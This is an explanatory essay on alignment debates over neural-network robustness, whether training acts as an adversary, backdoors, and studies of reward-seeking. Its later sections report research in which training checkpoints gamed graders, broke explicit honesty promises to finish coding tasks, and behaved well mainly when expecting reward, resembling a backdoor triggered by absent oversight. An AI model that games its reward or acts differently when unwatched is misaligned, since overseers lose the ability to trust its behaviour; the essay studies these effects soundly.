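Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. People who disagree about how hard that is often appeal to how robust or fragile neural networks are, and experiments on weights can test some of their claims. But experiments with random damage to the weights can't settle claims about targeted damage, and experiments with either kind of damage can't settle claims about which weights ordinary training produces.

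### Is training an adversary?

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher on the optimistic side of the debate, argued that the habits of computer security fit alignment badly. People who defend computers face attackers who study each defence and look for a way round it, so a method that blocks 99% of new attacks today may soon block almost none. The laws that govern training by gradient descent are, in Pope's words, not "thinking back", so if a training technique produces an AI system with good values 99% of the time, using it once doesn't make it less likely to work the next time.

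As a claim about weights, Pope's argument predicts that the share of networks that end at harmful settings will stay about the same however many networks developers train with the same technique. Only training results can test this, and so far they mostly support Pope. Ordinary runs from random starting weights rarely end in bad minima, and the researchers who reached one had to push training towards it.

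But the prediction holds only while the loss doesn't reward getting past the technique. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers train a model on programming tasks and add a check that catches 99% of cheating. One answer in 10,000 uses a trick that the check misses, and the trick earns more reward than honest work. If each round of training doubles the odds of that trick, about 9% of answers will use it after ten rounds. Gradient descent makes the trick more common because it earns more reward, without any intent to evade the check. The check works as well as before on the cheating it was built to catch, but most of the remaining cheating is now of the kind it misses.

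To avoid such outcomes, Pope advised against rewarding AI systems for bad actions. One critic asked whether this just meant using the true reward function, which nobody knows how to write down. Pope had already conceded that the advice is hard to follow, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward. Another critic objected that even if the rewards in training are perfect, a system may later encounter a tempting bad action that never came up in training.

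Pope also argued that trained networks differ from one another much less than the size of weight space suggests, because developers use few learning methods and much of the same text. As evidence, Pope cited earlier work that trained a network with about 30 million weights along only 40 or so directions, each of which changes many weights together. Pope acknowledged that ordinary training is much less restricted. But if it also keeps to relatively few directions, the share of harmful settings along the paths that training takes matters more than the share in all of weight space, though an attacker has no reason to stay on those paths.

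### Are networks fragile in the way an aircraft is?

John David Pressman, who writes about AI, disputes the idea that neural networks are fragile. A Boeing 747 may stop working in mid-air if someone removes a few parts, but Pressman thinks networks are different because their internal values vary continuously and a network can work over a range of them. When researchers disable part of a network, later parts often correct the error without retraining. Adding noise to the word vectors of GPT models can even improve the models. Programmers also regularly find that a network trained with several bugs in the code still works, only less well.

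A well-known counterexample is "SolidGoldMagikarp", one of a few tokens that made language models behave bizarrely. Pressman regards this as an ordinary software error. The token stayed in the vocabulary after the text containing it was no longer in the training data, so the model never learned how to use it.

The testable version of Pressman's view is that a network's performance declines gradually as random changes to its weights grow. Experiments with random damage support this for many networks, including the language models that sit in wide basins. Exceptions include bit errors in bfloat16 models and the sudden loss of refusals at the edge of a safety basin.

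Aimed damage is different, because zeroing a super weight is very much like removing a critical part from an aircraft. The comparison with the 747 may also understate how much damage an aircraft tolerates, since it can fly without most of its parts, such as a seat or a reading light. Networks and aircraft both have a few parts they can't work without. Pressman's view is right about a typical weight, but an argument fails if it needs that view to hold for every weight.

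Pope made a similar argument using larger changes. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a transformer does little harm, and developers can double a model's size without disaster, while a rocket with a fuel tank twice as large would explode. Developers can also record how fine-tuning on a task changed the weights, then add that change to a model to improve it at the task or subtract it to make the model worse. But these additions and subtractions are chosen deliberately, so they are evidence that people can steer a model quite precisely through its weights, which helps attackers as well as developers.

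Random changes to a model's weights may be less neutral than the basin experiments suggest. *Neural Thickets* (2026) argues that a pretrained model's weights are densely surrounded by variants that do better at particular tasks. Its training method samples random changes, tests each one, and combines the predictions of the best-performing models. Choosing the best of many random changes is a crude form of targeted search. Harmful variants could also be common nearby, and averaging results over random directions would not reveal them if each did harm in only one narrow area.

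### Adversaries after training

Pope's critics mostly accepted that training itself is not an adversary. One replied that the danger lies in what training produces, since a neutral process with the wrong loss function and data could still produce a system that works against its developers. Another drew the same distinction between training and the minds it creates. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI system would be an adversary, and that a security mindset would then be appropriate.

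That leaves a narrower disagreement about how many combinations of loss function and training data lead to a misaligned system. The critic thought that most of them do, so developers need a security mindset when they choose what to optimize. Pope replied that large pretrained models have made that choice much easier, because they already tend to generalize sensibly from limited examples. Pope cited the language model RoBERTa, which learned superficial shortcuts from a small set of fine-tuning examples when it had little pretraining, but learned the proper linguistic rule when it had more. Training results like these are the right kind of evidence for this disagreement, which no experiment with noise or bit flips could settle.

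Human attackers already exist, as Pope also granted. For inputs, Pope answers that people aren't perfectly robust either, since torture or starvation could make anyone behave badly, and that the important question is whether a system steers towards or away from inputs that would corrupt it. This answer doesn't apply to weights, because a model can refuse to continue a suspicious conversation but can't ordinarily avoid a flipped bit or a replaced file. The people who run the machine have to protect the weights.

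Pressman credits Pope with the point that making AI systems robust to adversaries also makes them less corrigible, or harder for people to correct. Robustness to weight changes conflicts directly with corrigibility, because developers correct a model by changing its weights. Training that makes a model resist an attacker's fine-tuning might make it resist the developer's fine-tuning too.

In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini argues that adversaries are worth studying even if nobody is attacking, because they provide an estimate of the true worst case. If someone trying to make a model misbehave can't do it, the model won't misbehave by chance either.

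Attackers who can change the weights have nearly always succeeded. Their success rules out the reassurance Carlini describes, but it doesn't mean that chance or training would produce the same failure. A failed attack is also weak evidence unless the attack was a good one. Carlini demonstrated this with a published defence for an image classifier that was 92% accurate on ordinary images. Under the defence's own test attack, its accuracy rose to about 100%. When Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of the code, accuracy fell to 5%.

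Carlini warns more broadly that worst-case robustness is hard to achieve. Researchers had written more than nine thousand papers on adversarial images in about ten years, but progress on a standard benchmark had nearly stalled. Alignment is harder to test, because nobody has a formula that recognizes every harmful answer. Carlini therefore advises alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require solving adversarial examples first. Pope would presumably agree, since arguing that alignment needs good behaviour only in ordinary use is one way to follow that advice.

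### What each search optimizes

Carlini points out that training a model and attacking it with altered images use the same gradient descent. The two searches have very different objectives, however. Gradient descent can easily alter a picture of a cat so that a model labels it "guacamole", but this doesn't imply that it will find something equally perverse when it searches for weights.

An input attack has no side effects on other inputs, because altering a picture of a cat doesn't affect how the network labels a dog. Training uses one set of weights for all examples, so a weight change that exploits one example usually raises the loss on others, and the average loss includes that increase.

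Suppose a change to the weights would lower the loss on one training example by 2 and raise it by 0.01 on each of the other 999. The total loss would rise by 9.99 − 2 = 7.99, and the average by about 0.008, so gradient descent on the average loss moves away from the change. An attacker who gives equal weight to the one example and to the average of the rest would make the change, because the attacker's objective falls by 2 − 0.01 = 1.99 and the harm to the other examples is no longer enough to prevent it.

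| Search | What it changes | What it optimizes | How side effects count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input attack | One input | One wrong output | There are none on other inputs |
| Training | The weights | Average over all examples | In full |
| Weight attack | The weights | The attacker's aim | As much as the attacker chooses |

The restraint is weaker than in this example when a change has hardly any side effects. Training would also make the change if it raised the loss on each of the other examples by less than about 0.002. Networks can memorize wrongly labelled examples in this way. With a million examples, the increase would have to be below about 0.000002, so more data strengthens the restraint, at least for changes that raise the loss across all the examples.

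The best backdoors barely reduce ordinary accuracy, so the pressure to preserve accuracy probably wouldn't keep training away from them. Training usually doesn't produce them simply because none of its examples rewards the backdoor behaviour, so their absence isn't evidence that training filters out harmful weights.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Averaging the loss over many examples discourages exploits that lower it on only a few. If the training signal often rewards the wrong behaviour, however, averaging reinforces that behaviour. Suppose a scoring flaw lets a certain strategy lower the loss by 2 on 300 of 1,000 tasks, while the strategy raises the loss by 0.01 on each of the other 700. The average loss falls by about 0.59, so training favours the bad behaviour even without an attacker.

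The risk is clearest in reinforcement learning, where a model tries different answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward typically comes from an automated grader. Even a trait that earns no reward can spread if it is more common in highly rewarded answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a habit appears in 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 50% overall. If training raises the share of right answers to 80% and changes nothing else, the habit will appear in 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of answers.

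*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In a toy model, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, although the reward never depended on them. The equation tracked these changes closely. A trait that no answer displayed could not become more or less common, but an attacker who writes to the weights directly can install behaviour that the model never showed.

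Training could reinforce seeking reward for its own sake because it helps a model score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-aligned one give the same answers and receive the same reward. Like good and bad minima with equal training loss, they differ only in situations that training didn't cover. Adding more training examples may not separate them, because a competent reward-seeker can predict what the grader will reward in those examples too.

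To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They

1. took a checkpoint, a saved stage of training, and made two copies;
2. fine-tuned one copy on invented documents which stated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents that stated the reverse;
3. gave both copies programming tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

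The beliefs were put into the weights because a model that reads such claims in a prompt may not believe them, or may recognize that it is being tested. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. The run trained only capabilities, not safety, so the results don't describe the released model.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Difference (points) |
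|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the extra fine-tuning as after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Its honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it expected the grader to reward honesty. Across 14 other coding evaluations, models also followed the grader's supposed preferences more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied. Their choices between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had probably not just become more obedient to the documents in general.

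In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, with a version trained to cheat on tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86.

This evidence from training counts against any argument that harmful weights are safely out of reach because training never aims at them. Pope's point about adversaries still holds, since nothing in the o3 run was trying to defeat its developers. But a model that behaves well only when it expects a grader to reward it could behave quite differently without one. To its developers, this would look much like a backdoor triggered by the absence of oversight.

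More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* proposes this using a mathematical toy model of reinforcement learning. A trick that exploits one grader works in only one kind of task, while a reward-seeking model, which works out what each grader rewards, can do well in all of them. Averaging over many tasks therefore favours the most general exploit. In the toy model, reward-seeking can be very rare at the start and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to study such effects in real models by measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

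Reward-seeking doesn't seem to increase in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji found no such effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models might differ in how much reinforcement learning they had, or in how easily they could exploit their graders. Repeating the test on models trained with the same graders but different amounts of reinforcement learning would help separate these explanations.
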